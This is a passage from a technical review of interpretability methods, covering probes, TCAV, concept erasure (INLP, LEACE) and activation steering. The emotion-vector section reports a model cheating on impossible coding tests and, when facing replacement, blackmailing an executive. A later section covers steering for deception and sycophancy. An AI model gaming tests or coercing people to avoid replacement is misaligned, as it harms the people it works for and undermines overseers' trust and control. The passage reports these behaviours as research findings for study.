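On layer 0, the probe was more accurate on the random tags than on the real ones. This makes sense because layer 0 gives "love" the same vector whether it is a noun or a verb, which is enough to look up its random tag but not always its real one. The code for the random tags was still much longer. Across ten probe designs, accuracy on layer 0 was higher for the random tags in eight, but the code was shorter for the real tags in all ten. Code length was also more stable between training runs. Changing only the random seed could reverse the ranking of layers 1 and 2 by accuracy, but not by code length.

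Description length removes much of the need to tune the probe by hand, but the analyst must still choose which family of probes to train.

### Whether a layer can add information

Pimentel and colleagues made a more basic objection. If the purpose of probing is to find out how much information a layer contains about a property, they argue, then the natural measure is mutual information:

I(T; R) = H(T) − H(T | R).

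Here T is the property, such as a word's part of speech, and R is the activation vector. H(T) is the uncertainty about T, in bits, and H(T | R) is the uncertainty that remains once R is known. A probe's average loss is never below H(T | R), apart from sampling error, so each probe gives a lower bound on the mutual information, H(T) − H(T | R). The probe with the lowest loss gives the tightest bound, and the analyst should use it however complex it is. On this view, it doesn't matter whether the probe learned the task or the layer encodes it.

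The next step undermines the whole exercise. BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018, almost certainly gives a different vector to every word in every sentence. In principle, therefore, someone could recover the sentence from the vectors. Processing can't add information about T, and reversible processing can't lose any, so

I(T; BERT(S)) = I(T; S),

where S is the sentence. BERT's activations contain exactly as much information about grammar as the text does. The same holds for any other layer or network from which the sentence can be recovered, trained or not. A perfect probe would tell us about the language and nothing about the model.

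Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues (2021), in *Conditional probing*, accept the mathematics and conclude that mutual information is the wrong measure. An encrypted document contains as much information about its topic as the readable version, because mutual information ignores the work of decrypting it. A network that turns text into activations has done some of the work for the next layer, and this is what they want a probe to measure. They use V-information, which replaces the remaining uncertainty with the lowest loss that any probe in a chosen family V can reach:

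I_V(R → T) = H_V(T) − H_V(T | R).

If V contains every possible function, this quantity is mutual information again. If V contains only linear probes, it measures how much information a linear probe can extract, and a layer can increase that amount. Choosing V means adopting a hypothesis about how the network stores the property. For linear probes, this is the linear representation hypothesis.

Pimentel and colleagues had anticipated part of this reply. They acknowledge that BERT may make grammatical information easier to extract, and they urge researchers to define ease of extraction precisely. The disagreement is therefore narrower than it seems, since both sides accept that a layer can make information in the text more accessible but can't add to it. A probe's score is evidence of how accessible the information is to that kind of probe, so any claim based on the score has to specify the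 kind of probe used.

### Words alone and untrained networks

A simple baseline often explains much of a probe's score. Pimentel and colleagues compared multilingual BERT with fastText, a set of static word vectors like GloVe, in eleven languages. For parts of speech, BERT's activations gave a better estimate than fastText in only five languages, and the gain was less than 9% of the total uncertainty in each. In English, the gain was 0.16 bits out of 3.61. For the grammatical relation between two words, which depends more on the sentence, BERT did better in all eleven languages, but by at most 12%.

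BERT scored slightly lower than fastText on parts of speech in Basque, Finnish, Turkish and some other languages. BERT's activations can't contain less information about part of speech than fastText's vectors, because they also identify the word. The probes extracted less of that information from a limited training set. These results support measuring how easily information can be extracted.

Subtracting a baseline can also hide what a layer contributes. For example, a layer might represent part of speech only for words that can have more than one. Since most words are unambiguous, a probe on this layer would do worse than one on the word vectors, even though the layer has information about the ambiguous words that the word vectors lack. Hewitt and colleagues deal with this by training one probe on the word vector alone and another on the word vector together with the activation. The difference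 between their scores measures what the activation contributes beyond the word.

For parts of speech in ELMo, simple subtraction gave 0.20 bits for layer 1 and 0.16 for layer 2. The conditional method gave 0.22 and 0.20, halving the gap between the layers. Much of layer 2's apparent loss was information that the word vector already contained. In RoBERTa, a later relative of BERT, part-of-speech information from context also remained available in deeper layers than simple subtraction had indicated. For names and sentiment, the conditional method did not change the pattern across layers.

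An untrained network is a stricter baseline than word vectors because it combines information from neighbouring words. Voita and Titov made one by keeping ELMo's trained layer 0 and replacing all later weights with random matrices. The table gives accuracy in per cent, then the online code length in thousands of bits.

| Task | Word vectors | Untrained layer 1 | Trained layer 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
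| Part of speech | 91.3; 462 | 95.7; 294 | 97.8; 192 |
| Type of phrase | 75.9; 1,149 | 77.6; 1,081 | 86.4; 570 |
| Whether two phrases refer to the same thing | 89.9; 60 | 90.7; 65 | 92.9; 51 |
| Relation between two things | 55.8; 15.9 | 69.1; 11.8 | 75.2; 8.8 |

Random weights account for about two thirds of the improvement in accuracy over word vectors for parts of speech, but about a sixth for types of phrase. A probe score therefore means little without the baseline for the same task. The code lengths separate the trained layer from the untrained one more clearly, except that layer 2 of the trained network had a slightly longer variational code than the untrained one when the task was to decide whether two phrases refer to the same thing.

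These baselines help show how much of a score comes from the trained network, but they don't test whether the network uses the property. *Response-Relevant Information Is Not Sufficient for Neural Training-State Equivalence* (2026) cites earlier findings that a probe's accuracy is not correlated with how important the property is to the network's task. A TCAV score, however, is a claim about the network's output, so testing it requires a network for which researchers know what affects the output.

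### Captions of varying reliability

Kim and colleagues trained four such networks on pictures of zebras, cabs and cucumbers with a word printed at the bottom. For one network, the word always named the class. For the other three, a random word such as "rabbit" sometimes replaced the correct caption, with a different probability for each network. A network could learn to classify by the picture, the caption or both.

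To estimate whether a network relied on the picture or the caption, the team tested it on pictures without captions. If accuracy stayed high, the network could classify images from the picture alone. They then trained CAVs for the picture, using photographs of the class, and for the caption, using images with all the pixels outside the caption shuffled.

For cabs, accuracy without captions and the TCAV score for the picture were both high at every noise level. For cucumbers, some networks relied on the caption. Accuracy without captions rose with the noise, as expected when captions become less useful, and the picture's TCAV score rose too. TCAV scores therefore reflected a real difference between networks that had learned the same classes.

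The test is fairly easy, since a printed word and a photograph are very different concepts and their CAVs were unlikely to become entangled. Accuracy without captions is also only an approximate measure of how much a network relies on them, because a network that recognises cabs without captions could still respond strongly to a caption when there is one. Kim and colleagues describe the match as close but give no statistic.

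They also asked whether people could get the same answer from saliency maps, which mark the pixels that most affect a network's output. Fifty workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk each saw maps from one network trained with either 0% or 100% caption noise. For each of three classes and two kinds of map, a worker looked at four images with their maps and rated the importance of the picture and the caption on ten-point scales.

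The workers identified the more important concept 52% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. They were very confident in their wrong answers about as often as in their right ones. Whenever one kind of map led people to the correct answer, the other kind did not. These results are good evidence against relying on those maps for this question. But the workers never saw any TCAV scores, so the study doesn't show that people understand TCAV better, or that they would avoid overconfidence with it.

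### Red triangles

Nicolson and colleagues wanted a harder test in which concepts occur together. Each image in their synthetic dataset, Elements, contains four objects that vary in colour, shape, texture, size and position. The classes are combinations of concepts, such as "striped triangles", and an image belongs to a class if it contains at least one matching object. Because every combination has a class, a network has to distinguish the concepts to be accurate. The researchers can also choose which concepts occur together in training.

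The first test used a small image classifier trained on a version of the data in which every combination was equally likely. For the class "striped triangles", TCAV correctly gave only "striped" and "triangle" high scores in several layers.

In a second version, triangles could have any colour but no other shape could be red. The class still depended only on shape and texture, but "red" now had a high score too. Of the 5,000 test images, 2,374 contained a striped triangle, and the network classified all of those correctly. Nicolson and colleagues conclude that the network probably didn't use red, and that the score was high because the CAV for "red" was entangled with the one for "triangle". The two CAVs had a small positive cosine similarity. In a third version, where red and triangle always occurred together, the similarity was nearly as high as between two CAVs for the same concept.

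Perfect accuracy on those images makes reliance on red unlikely but doesn't rule it out. In the second version a red object is always a triangle, so red is evidence for the class, and the network could have given it a little weight without making any mistakes. Changing only the colour of some objects and measuring the logit would show whether it did.

The entanglement could come from the examples used to probe the network rather than from the network itself. The positive examples for "red" contained only red objects, with shapes that occur in the dataset. If they followed the rule of the second version, every object was a triangle, and any method would have found a mixture of red and triangle. The result is a clear warning about TCAV as people use it, but it can't separate the effect of the training data from that of the probe dataset.

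A similar doubt applies to another observation. CAVs for different colours often had negative similarity, and Nicolson and colleagues suggest that the network had encoded "red" partly as "not blue" and "not green". Suppose instead that a layer stores three colours along perpendicular directions r, g and b. If all positive examples are red and the negative ones have equal shares of each colour, the difference in means for "red" is

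r − (r + g + b)/3 = (2r − g − b)/3.

The direction for "blue" is (2b − r − g)/3, and the cosine between the two is −0.5. The probe dataset alone can therefore produce the negative similarity.

### Two layers, one concept

Nonlinear steps between layers usually prevent directions in two layers from having the same effect, as described earlier. Nicolson and colleagues prove exactly when two directions can match. Let f be the part of the network between the layers, u a direction in the earlier layer and v a direction in the later one. Adding u has the same effect as adding v if

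f(a + u) = f(a) + v

for every activation vector a. Since v doesn't depend on a, differentiating both sides gives f′(a + u) = f′(a), so the derivative of f has to repeat with period u. Integrating then gives

f(a) = g(a) + Ma + b,

where g also repeats with period u, M is a matrix and b is a constant vector. The matching direction is v = Mu, which must not be zero.

In one dimension, f(a) = 2a + sin a meets the condition, because adding u = 2π to the input always adds v = 4π to the output. Any purely linear f meets it too. But there is no reason to expect a network to contain a function that repeats exactly along a CAV.

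The theorem requires exact equality for every input, but two layers can have the same TCAV score as long as the signs of their derivatives agree. Experiments are needed to measure how often the signs disagree.

CAVs from different layers can give conflicting scores even when their classifiers are accurate. In Elements, "cross" had a positive effect on a class in one layer and a negative effect in the next, with classifiers over 93% accurate in every layer tested. In a ResNet-50 trained on ordinary photographs, "striped" raised the logits for "tiger" and "leopard" in a late layer, while earlier layers showed no sensitivity to it. Those CAVs were over 96% accurate.

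To measure agreement, Nicolson and colleagues count the share q of layers in which a concept's TCAV score is above the average for random CAVs, and compute

agreement = |2(q − 0.5)|.

This agreement score is 1 if all layers are on the same side and 0 if they split evenly. With four layers, a split of three to one gives 0.5. The mean was 0.841 for Elements and 0.868 for ResNet-50 (six classes and 16 concepts), so on average about 92% or 93% of layers were on the majority side. Even splits were rare, at 5.5% of cases for Elements and 2.1% for ResNet-50. But the score was 0.5 or less in 23% of cases for Elements and 14% for ResNet-50, so an analyst who tests only one layer risks reporting a direction of effect that is reversed in other layers.

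### Position in the image

Nicolson and colleagues test whether a CAV stands for "striped" or only for "stripes on the left" by computing its length at each position in the layer's grid, which shows where in the image it is sensitive. The average map was nearly uniform when the concept could appear anywhere in the positive examples, and concentrated on one side when the concept appeared only on that side. Even with varied positions, the map for a single CAV could be uneven, and the unevenness averaged out only over several runs.

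They then tested TCAV on classes that depend on position, such as "striped triangles on the left". The TCAV scores for "striped on the left" and "triangle on the left" were high, as they should be. The scores for the same concepts on the right often did not differ significantly from those of random CAVs. TCAV recovered the known dependence on position because the analysts had built position into the positive examples.

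Besides comparing TCAV scores across layers, Nicolson and colleagues recommend two checks before interpreting a score. One is to compare the CAVs of related concepts to see whether concepts that should be independent have similar directions, and whether the CAVs of opposite concepts point away from each other. The other is to map the CAV's length over the image and compare the map with where the concept should appear. They try all three checks on a melanoma classifier, where comparing opposite concepts reveals a fault in the negative examples.

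These checks can miss a flaw that affects every layer alike, such as a probe dataset in which all red objects are triangles. Comparing CAVs can reveal entanglement only between concepts for which the analyst has collected examples.

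## Interventions: removing or adding the concept

A probe can read information that the rest of the network ignores, such as the value of a coordinate that every later layer multiplies by zero. An intervention edits the activations and lets the later layers run as usual, so it can show whether they use the information. Changing the ignored coordinate, for example, would never change the output. Setting the French neuron to zero was a small intervention. The methods below edit directions across a whole layer, and they make much larger changes than the tiny steps that TCAV measures.

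### Removing one probe after another

The obvious way to remove a concept is to train a linear probe, take its weight vector w, and subtract from each activation a the part that lies along w:

a′ = a − (w·a / w·w) w.

This probe now gives every input the same score, but a new probe may still detect the concept. In the earlier two-dimensional example, where stripes changed only the first coordinate and contrast changed both, the best classifier was w = (1, −0.8), with an AUC of 0.88. Removing that direction leaves only the component along (0.8, 1), and a probe on that component still has an AUC of 0.63.

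*Null It Out* (2020) therefore repeats the step, using a method called iterative nullspace projection (INLP). INLP trains a probe, removes its direction, and repeats this on what is left until no probe does better than guessing the most common label. Each round may also remove information about other things. In the example, the second round would remove the only remaining direction, so the contrast reading would disappear along with the stripes.

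Removing the difference in means, (1, 0), would have been enough, because the coordinate that remains has an AUC of 0.50. *Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush* (2022) tested this on gender in word embeddings. A single projection hid gender from linear probes about as well as 35 rounds of INLP, and changed the similarities between other words less.

### Amnesic probing

Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, used INLP to find out which grammatical properties BERT needs to predict words. For each of six properties, they collected activations from BERT's final layer and ran INLP until a linear probe scored within one percentage point of guessing. They then passed the edited activations to the step that predicts the word, and measured how often the prediction was still right.

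Accuracy could fall simply because INLP removes so many directions, so the team removed the same number of random directions as a control. INLP could also remove other properties correlated with the target, so the team gave the correct labels back to the model as extra inputs and retrained the prediction step. If accuracy recovers, losing the labelled property is enough to explain the damage.

The table gives the results, in per cent, when the input included the word BERT had to predict. BERT was right 94% of the time without any edit.

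| Property | Probe accuracy (guessing) | Directions removed | Word accuracy, random removal | Word accuracy, property removed | Word accuracy, labels given back |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical relation | 76.0 (11.4) | 738 | 12.3 | 7.1 | 73.8 |
| Part of speech, 45 tags | 89.5 (13.2) | 585 | 56.5 | 12.3 | 92.7 |
| Part of speech, 12 tags | 92.3 (31.8) | 264 | 89.7 | 61.9 | 97.3 |
| Type of name | 93.5 (86.1) | 133 | 92.6 | 83.1 | 96.1 |
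| Start of a phrase | 85.1 (59.3) | 36 | 93.8 | 94.2 | 97.0 |
| End of a phrase | 83.1 (58.5) | 22 | 93.9 | 94.3 | 96.9 |

A probe could read well where phrases start and end, but removing this information did no harm. The next step does not need it, though BERT may have used it in earlier layers.

Elazar and colleagues also conclude that probe accuracy does not correlate with a property's importance. Across the six properties, the rank correlation between probe accuracy and the drop in word accuracy is −0.09. But the drops come from edits of very different sizes. To remove grammatical relations, INLP deleted 738 of the layer's 768 dimensions, and deleting 738 random ones lowered word accuracy nearly as much. Measuring each drop from the random control instead gives a correlation of 0.58. With only six properties, neither correlation is reliable. The phrase-boundary result is enough to show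 that high probe accuracy does not guarantee that the model uses a property, but the six results can't establish that probe accuracy and importance are unrelated in general.

When the team hid the word from BERT and removed information about 12 part-of-speech tags, accuracy on determiners such as "a" fell from 82% to 17% and on conjunctions from 78% to 4%, while accuracy on nouns fell only from 43% to 34%. In sentences the team inspected, BERT predicted "rotate", "say" and "final" in place of "and", "of" and "a". It could no longer tell that the gap needed a function word, as one would expect of a model without part-of-speech information.

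### Equal means and the smallest edit

*LEACE* (2023), short for least-squares concept erasure, proves that an edit prevents every linear probe from beating a constant prediction if and only if it gives the positive and negative examples the same average activation.

A sketch in two dimensions shows why. A probe gives the activation (a₁, a₂) the score

s = w₁a₁ + w₂a₂ + b.

If the two averages are equal, the average score is the same number c in both groups. The usual losses for training probes are convex functions of the score, and the average of a convex function is never below its value at the average. The probe's loss is therefore at least as high as that of a rule that gives every input the score c.

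Now suppose the averages differ by Δ = (Δ₁, Δ₂). The best constant prediction under logistic loss gives every input the probability π, the share of positive examples. As w₁ and w₂ increase from zero, the loss changes at the rates

−π(1 − π)Δ₁ and −π(1 − π)Δ₂.

At least one rate isn't zero, so a linear probe can achieve a lower loss than the constant by using a small weight with the same sign as the corresponding difference.

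Any linear edit that turns Δ into zero makes the averages equal. LEACE is the one that changes the activations least, measured by mean squared distance. For a yes-or-no concept, it simplifies to

a′ = a − [f·(a − μ)] Δ, with f = Σ⁻¹Δ / (Δ·Σ⁻¹Δ),

where μ and Σ are the mean and covariance of all the activations together. The edit measures the concept with the LDA filter, then subtracts it along the difference in means. In the example, f is (1, −0.8). If μ is zero, LEACE leaves a₂ alone and replaces a₁ with 0.8a₂, so the first coordinate keeps its response to contrast and loses only its response to stripes. With equally large groups, the mean squared change is 0.61, compared with 1.25 for setting a₁ to a constant. If the activations have zero mean, unit variance and no correlations, the filter and the difference in means point the same way. *MidSteer* (2026) proves that in this case LEACE coincides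 with the way steering methods usually delete a concept.

*LEACE* repeated amnesic probing on BERT with 18 part-of-speech tags. INLP removed 360 dimensions in 20 rounds, and a probe could still do better than guessing, while LEACE removed only 17 dimensions. The two methods led to different conclusions about where BERT uses parts of speech. With INLP the damage was greatest at layer 6, but with LEACE it stayed mild until layer 8 and peaked at layer 11. *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE* (2025) found a more serious problem with INLP. In two of its three cases, removing random directions hurt the main task more than removing the property with INLP, so by the original criterion there was no evidence that the model used the property. This never happened with LEACE or with a single projection along the difference in means.

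The guarantee covers only linear probes. In the earlier case where zebras and deckchairs sit on opposite sides of everything without stripes, the averages are already equal, so LEACE would change nothing and a curved classifier would still find the stripes. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) also points out that a linear score can still be informative, as measured by AUC, when the averages are equal. Suppose all negative examples score 0, while three quarters of the positive ones score 1 and the rest score −3. Both averages are 0, but the AUC is 0.75.

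Equal overall averages can also hide differences within subgroups. *LEACE* removed gender from BERT's activations for short biographies, then used a classifier to predict each person's profession. The typical gap between men and women in the share of people classified correctly fell from 0.198 to 0.084, but rose to 0.158 when the classifier could adapt to the edited activations. This is probably because the average activations for men and women still differed within professions, which the edit does not constrain.

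### Adding a direction

Steering replaces an activation a with a + αv, where v is a concept direction and α sets the strength. If v is the difference in means, α = 1 moves the average negative example onto the average positive one. Removal tests whether later layers depend on the direction, while addition tests whether the direction is enough to change the output. A model might respond to a direction that it rarely uses in ordinary predictions, so successful steering is weaker evidence than successful removal that the model normally uses the direction.

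Board games allow an unusually exact version of this test, because the rules determine which moves should become legal or illegal when the board changes. The Othello network mentioned earlier was trained only to predict legal moves, yet linear probes could read from its activations which discs were "mine" and which "yours". In *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (2023), Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg pushed the activations along the probes' directions to change a disc's apparent owner. The network's predictions shifted towards the moves legal on the altered board. General damage to the activations would be very unlikely to produce that particular set of moves.

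For truth, there is no rulebook for the right size of the effect, so Marks and Tegmark (2024) compared it with the gap between true and false statements. Bajwa and Poesio (2026), in *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models*, describe the measure and reuse it. The model judges a statement, and D is the probability of the answer "true" minus that of "false". The normalised indirect effect is

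NIE = (D_steered − D_false) / (D_true − D_false),

where D_steered is the average for false statements after steering. Suppose D is −0.6 for false statements, 0.6 for true ones, and 0.3 for false ones after steering. The NIE is then 0.75, so steering closed three quarters of the gap.

Marks and Tegmark intervened on a small group of activations in Llama-2 models, using statements of a different kind from those in the probe dataset. They compared directions found by difference in means, logistic regression and a method that needs no labels. The difference in means had the largest effect, although it was worse than logistic regression at distinguishing true statements from false ones in the 7-billion-parameter model and only about as good in the 13- and 70-billion-parameter models. Steering is evidence that the direction affects the model's judgement of truth, at least when the model is asked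 to judge. It is less clear whether the same direction determines if the model tells the truth when it writes freely.

### Emotion vectors

In *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026) steered Claude Sonnet 4.5 with the emotion directions described earlier. They first asked the model to choose between activities from a set of 64, such as "be trusted with something important to someone" and "format data into tables and spreadsheets", and turned its choices into Elo scores, the ratings used for chess players. They then steered with 35 emotion vectors, one at a time, on the tokens naming half of the activities.

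Steering with "blissful" raised the scores of those activities by 212 points on average, and steering with "hostile" lowered them by 303. The team had also measured how strongly each emotion's activation correlated with the model's preferences without steering. These correlations closely predicted the steering effects (r = 0.85), which is better evidence than a single successful example. All 35 interventions had the same strength, so their opposite effects must depend on direction and not just on the size of the disturbance.

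The team also steered the model in evaluations of misconduct. In one, the model was given seven programming tasks with tests that no legitimate solution could pass, and the team counted how often it cheated, for example by writing code that worked only for the test cases. As the strength of the "desperate" vector went from −0.1 to 0.1 (as a share of the typical length of an activation vector), cheating rose from about 5% to about 70%. Increasing the strength of the "calm" vector reduced cheating from about 65% to about 10%. Text written under the "desperate" vector often showed no sign of desperation.

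In another test, the model worked as an email assistant and learned that an executive who was about to replace it was having an affair. An early version of the model blackmailed the executive in 22% of runs. Adding the "desperate" vector at a strength of 0.05 raised this to 72%, and adding the "calm" vector lowered it to zero. With the "angry" vector, the rate peaked at a strength of about 0.025 and then fell, apparently because at higher strengths the model told the whole company about the affair and so gave up its leverage.

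These effects are stronger evidence than the probe scores, because Barenholtz reproduced most of the decoding evidence using only static vectors for the emotion words. But steering doesn't show that "desperate" is the right label. The vector raises the score of "desperate", but also those of words such as "urgent" and "bankrupt". A direction for time pressure might also make a model cut corners on an impossible task or act rashly minutes before a deadline. One could test whether the vector represents desperation or time pressure by steering with a direction for calm urgency and seeing whether it has the same effect.

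### Whether the best detector steers best

The results for truth suggest that logistic regression finds the better detector and the difference in means finds the better direction for steering, as the earlier argument about classifier weights and patterns also implies. But this evidence came from different models, concepts and measures, so Bajwa and Poesio tested both detection and steering in one model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Their concepts were deception, high-stakes situations and sycophancy, meaning agreement with a user's false claim. They obtained each direction from logistic regression or a difference in means, and they used the last token, averaged the tokens or learned a weight for each.

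The table gives results on new kinds of examples. Steering strength is twice the gap between the group averages, and the NIE comes from asking the model whether the behaviour is present in a transcript.

| Behaviour | Best detector | AUC | Most effective direction | NIE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deception (role-play) | Logistic regression, average token | 0.71 | Difference in means, average token | 0.35 |
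| High stakes | Logistic regression, average token | 0.77 | Difference in means, average token | 1.34 |
| Sycophancy | Difference in means, last token | 0.88 | Logistic regression, learned weights | 0.77 |

The expected pattern held for deception and high stakes but was reversed for sycophancy. The sycophantic and honest replies followed a template and differed mostly in the final word, so averaging over tokens diluted the difference, which may explain the reversal. The last-token direction detected sycophancy best but was never used for steering, so it might have been best at both. For all three concepts, though, the best detector differed from the best steering direction tested, and the two usually came from different layers. High stakes, for example, were easiest to detect at layer 20 but easiest to change at layers 6 to 10.

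The choice of steering measure can matter even more. A separate model rated the steered replies for sycophancy on a scale from 1 to 10. On arithmetic questions, steering with the difference in means at a strength of 1 raised the rating from about 1 to 9.4, but the NIE was −0.92, meaning that the model became less inclined to recognise sycophancy in a transcript. For deception and high stakes, the NIE rose on new examples while the behaviour hardly changed. A direction can therefore change how a model judges a behaviour without changing the behaviour itself. Each rating is an average of only 24 replies, and nobody checked the ratings against human ones.

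A failure to steer is also weak evidence that a model doesn't use a concept, because success can depend on which token's activations are used to find the direction. Davarmanesh, Wilson and Radhakrishnan (2026), in *Efficient and accurate steering of Large Language Models through attention-guided feature learning*, tried to steer Llama-3.1-8B towards 512 concepts, including moods, fears and kinds of expert. Their positive examples were prompts that began with an instruction, such as to speak as someone who is afraid of marriage. Each direction came from the activations of one of four tokens at the end of the prompt. Using one token, steering succeeded for 75% of fears and 73% of moods. Using a second, it succeeded for only about 10% of fears but 99% of moods.

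To fix this, they choose, at each layer, the token with the most attention to the instruction. This raised the overall success rate to 78.2%, from 49.3% with the fixed token used in earlier work. They then replaced the yes-or-no labels with the amount of attention from the chosen token to the instruction in each prompt. These graded labels reflect that an instruction to be afraid of snakes should matter more to a question about fears than to one about the colour of the sky. Success rose above 90%, so a better-chosen direction could steer hundreds of concepts that had seemed impossible to steer.

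### From an effect to use

An edit aimed at one concept can disturb others that are correlated with it. After removing a concept, one can check for this directly by giving the model the labels back, as Elazar and colleagues did. This restored accuracy for five of their six properties, but only to 73.8% for grammatical relations, so INLP must have deleted something besides those relations. For steering, one can measure how the edit affects related concepts, for instance whether a "desperate" vector also changes the model's representations of urgency or fear. Specific predictions also help, as in the Othello result, which is convincing because changing one disc has consequences that changing another does not.

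Later layers can also restore a removed concept, so a removal with no effect doesn't prove that the model wasn't using the concept. Elazar and colleagues removed parts of speech from one layer of BERT and trained new probes on the layers after it. When the word was unmasked and the edit was in one of the first seven layers, the later probes' accuracy fell by only 6 to 13 percentage points. It fell by 17 to 46 points when the edit was in one of the remaining layers. INLP removes only the information that a linear probe can use, so later layers can rebuild the property from information encoded nonlinearly.

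To prevent such repairs, *LEACE* introduces concept scrubbing, which removes the concept at every layer. It fits an edit for the first layer, applies it, computes the next layer's activations from the edited ones, and fits the next edit to the result. In the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model, scrubbing parts of speech raised the loss from 0.69 to 1.73 bits per byte of text, while removing equally many random directions left it at 0.69. An older removal method that ignores correlations between coordinates raised the loss to 3.24. So part of any such increase comes from the method rather than the missing concept.

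Editing every layer also makes it more likely that later layers will receive activations unlike any that occurred in training. In the 12-billion-parameter Pythia model, scrubbing raised the loss from 0.62 to 3.20 bits per byte. Predicting each token from its overall frequency, without any context, would give a loss of 2.66. A model that had lost only part-of-speech information could still use token frequencies, so scrubbing probably damaged something else too.

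Random directions are the usual control for this kind of damage, but they have to match the size of the edit as well as the number of directions. In BERT's 768 dimensions, 17 random directions hold an average of 2.2% of the activations' variance. If the 17 concept directions hold much more, removing them disturbs the model more, whatever they represent. A stricter control would remove enough random directions to change the activations by the same distance. For steering, the control is a random vector of equal length or, better, a vector of equal length for an unrelated concept, since a random one may have little effect on the later layers. Keeping the steering strength low also limits the damage. In Bajwa and Poesio's sycophancy tests, a push of half the gap between the averages left the replies almost fully coherent, with a rating above 9 out of 10, while a push of twice the gap reduced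 the rating to 1.

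## Experiments that change the labelled examples

Every concept direction depends on both the network and the probe dataset. To find out how much the dataset matters, researchers keep the network fixed and change the examples.

### One classifier, two image collections

In *Overlooked Factors in Concept-based Explanations*, Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues (2022) explained the same classifier, a ResNet-18 that sorts images into 365 kinds of scene, with two collections of labelled photographs. The collections were ADE20k, with 19,733 images, and Pascal, with 10,103. Both are part of Broden, the dataset from *Network Dissection*.

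They trained two CAVs for each of 32 fairly common concepts, one on ADE20k and one on Pascal. On held-out images from the same collection, the CAVs had an average AUC of 0.92 for ADE20k and 0.88 for Pascal. But the cosine similarity between a concept's two CAVs averaged only 0.09. The highest was 0.27, for "ceiling". For "sofa" it was −0.01, although both sofa CAVs had an AUC above 0.9.

The study has no control for sampling noise, such as a comparison of CAVs from separate halves of one collection. Noise lowers the cosine even if both collections would give the same direction with unlimited images. Suppose each CAV is the true direction for its collection plus independent random error. Then

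observed cosine ≈ true cosine × √(c₁c₂),

where c₁ is the cosine between CAVs from two separate samples of the first collection, and c₂ is the same for the second. If both are 0.9, an observed cosine of 0.09 implies a true cosine of 0.1, and the collections really do give different directions. If both are 0.2, the true cosine is 0.45. Noise is unlikely to be the whole explanation, though. Chairs appear in 16.7% of ADE20k images and 13.5% of Pascal images, which leaves roughly 2,000 and 800 positive examples for training, and the cosine for "chair" was still only 0.03.

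The type of classifier may also contribute, because these CAVs are logistic regression weights, which also reflect variation unrelated to the concept. In the earlier worked example, the coordinates had a correlation of 0.8 and the best classifier was (1, −0.8). In a second collection with a correlation of −0.8, it would be (1, 0.8). Both classifiers do equally well, and stripes change the activations in the same way in both collections, yet the cosine between the classifiers is 0.22. The difference in means would be (1, 0) in both collections. A low cosine between CAVs is therefore weak evidence that the network represents sofas differently in the two collections. Comparing differences in means, or testing each CAV on images from the other collection, would be more informative.

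Ramaswamy and colleagues also applied *Network Dissection* with each collection, and 60 of 123 neurons got very different labels. (The paper's appendix lists 69, including milder cases such as "car" and "bus".) One neuron was labelled a pool table detector with ADE20k and a horse detector with Pascal. The team checked whether such neurons respond to both concepts, and found only seven that passed the method's 4% threshold for both labels within one collection. This check could miss some cases, because it can't detect a neuron's response to pool tables in a collection with hardly any pool tables.

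They also fitted a regression that predicts the classifier's output from the concepts present in each image. For cornfields, the concepts with the largest weights were "field", "plant", "sky" and "streetlight" with ADE20k, and "tire", "sky", "dog", "water" and "signboard" with Pascal. Dogs appear in 12% of Pascal images and 0.5% of ADE20k images. The photographs also differ in composition. Pascal bedroom images tend to show a person or an animal on a bed, while ADE20k bedroom images show whole rooms.

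To measure how far each collection is from the classifier's training data, the team retrained the last layer to imitate the original predictions on that collection's images. Even using all the features, not only labelled concepts, the retrained layer matched the original predictions on just 75.7% of ADE20k images and 63.7% of Pascal images. The team recommends a probe dataset that resembles the training data, and warns against applying an explanation to images unlike those in the probe dataset. These recommendations conflict if the network will be used on new kinds of images, in which case an analyst needs probe examples that resemble the training data as well as examples of the new images.

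### Concepts that are harder to learn than the class

An explanation such as "the network recognises bathrooms by their toilets" suggests that the network detects toilets first. Ramaswamy and colleagues reasoned that toilets should then be at least as easy to learn as bathrooms. They trained linear classifiers for the Broden concepts on features from a ResNet-18, and compared their average precision with the scene classifier's average precision on its own classes. Average precision is the precision averaged over thresholds from strict to lenient, and they adjusted it as if every concept and class appeared in 1 image in 365.

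The median was 7.6% for concepts and 37.5% for scenes. The gap was wider in a collection of bird photographs, at 2.3% for concepts and 65.9% for species. The team then analysed ten scenes with a method that expresses each prediction as a weighted sum of concept directions plus a remainder. For every scene, at least one of the top five concepts was harder to learn than the scene itself. "Bathroom" scored 43.3%, and all five of its top concepts scored lower: toilet (39.9%), shower (18.8%), countertop (12.6%), bathtub (11.1%) and screen door (9.6%).

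The comparison somewhat favours the scenes, because their scores come from a network trained on them. The concept scores come from linear classifiers, some trained with little more than ten positive examples, on the features of a network trained for something else. Features from a scene classifier gave similar results, but that network had not been trained on the concepts either.

A network can also recognise a class from many individually unreliable clues. If nine independent readings each distinguish bathrooms from other scenes with an AUC of 0.76, their sum does so with an AUC of 0.98. Some of those readings could be poor detectors of taps or towels and still help. Ramaswamy and colleagues call learnability a necessary condition for a correct explanation and advise using only concepts that are easier to learn than the class. That rule would exclude weak clues that the network relies on.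 The results are better read as a warning that a CAV's label can be misleading. If a CAV for "screen door" barely detects screen doors, its high score may have little to do with screen doors.

### Negative examples in a melanoma test

Nicolson and colleagues changed only the negative examples, whereas swapping whole collections changes the positive ones too. They trained a ResNet-50 to recognise melanoma, a skin cancer. Their medical concepts came from a dermatology collection in which experts had marked features such as streaks and blood vessels as regular, irregular or absent. They labelled three possible confounders themselves: rulers, dark corners and dark borders. Each concept had 70 images.

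With random skin images as negative examples, the medical CAVs were 50 to 65% accurate, where guessing gives 50%. With images in which the concept was marked "absent", they were 60 to 75% accurate. CAVs for the confounders were 80 to 90% accurate, which the team attributes to the confounders' simplicity. The random negatives may also have lowered the medical CAVs' accuracy, since some of those images presumably show streaks too. If a third of them did, even a perfect streak detector would be only 83% accurate on a balanced test.

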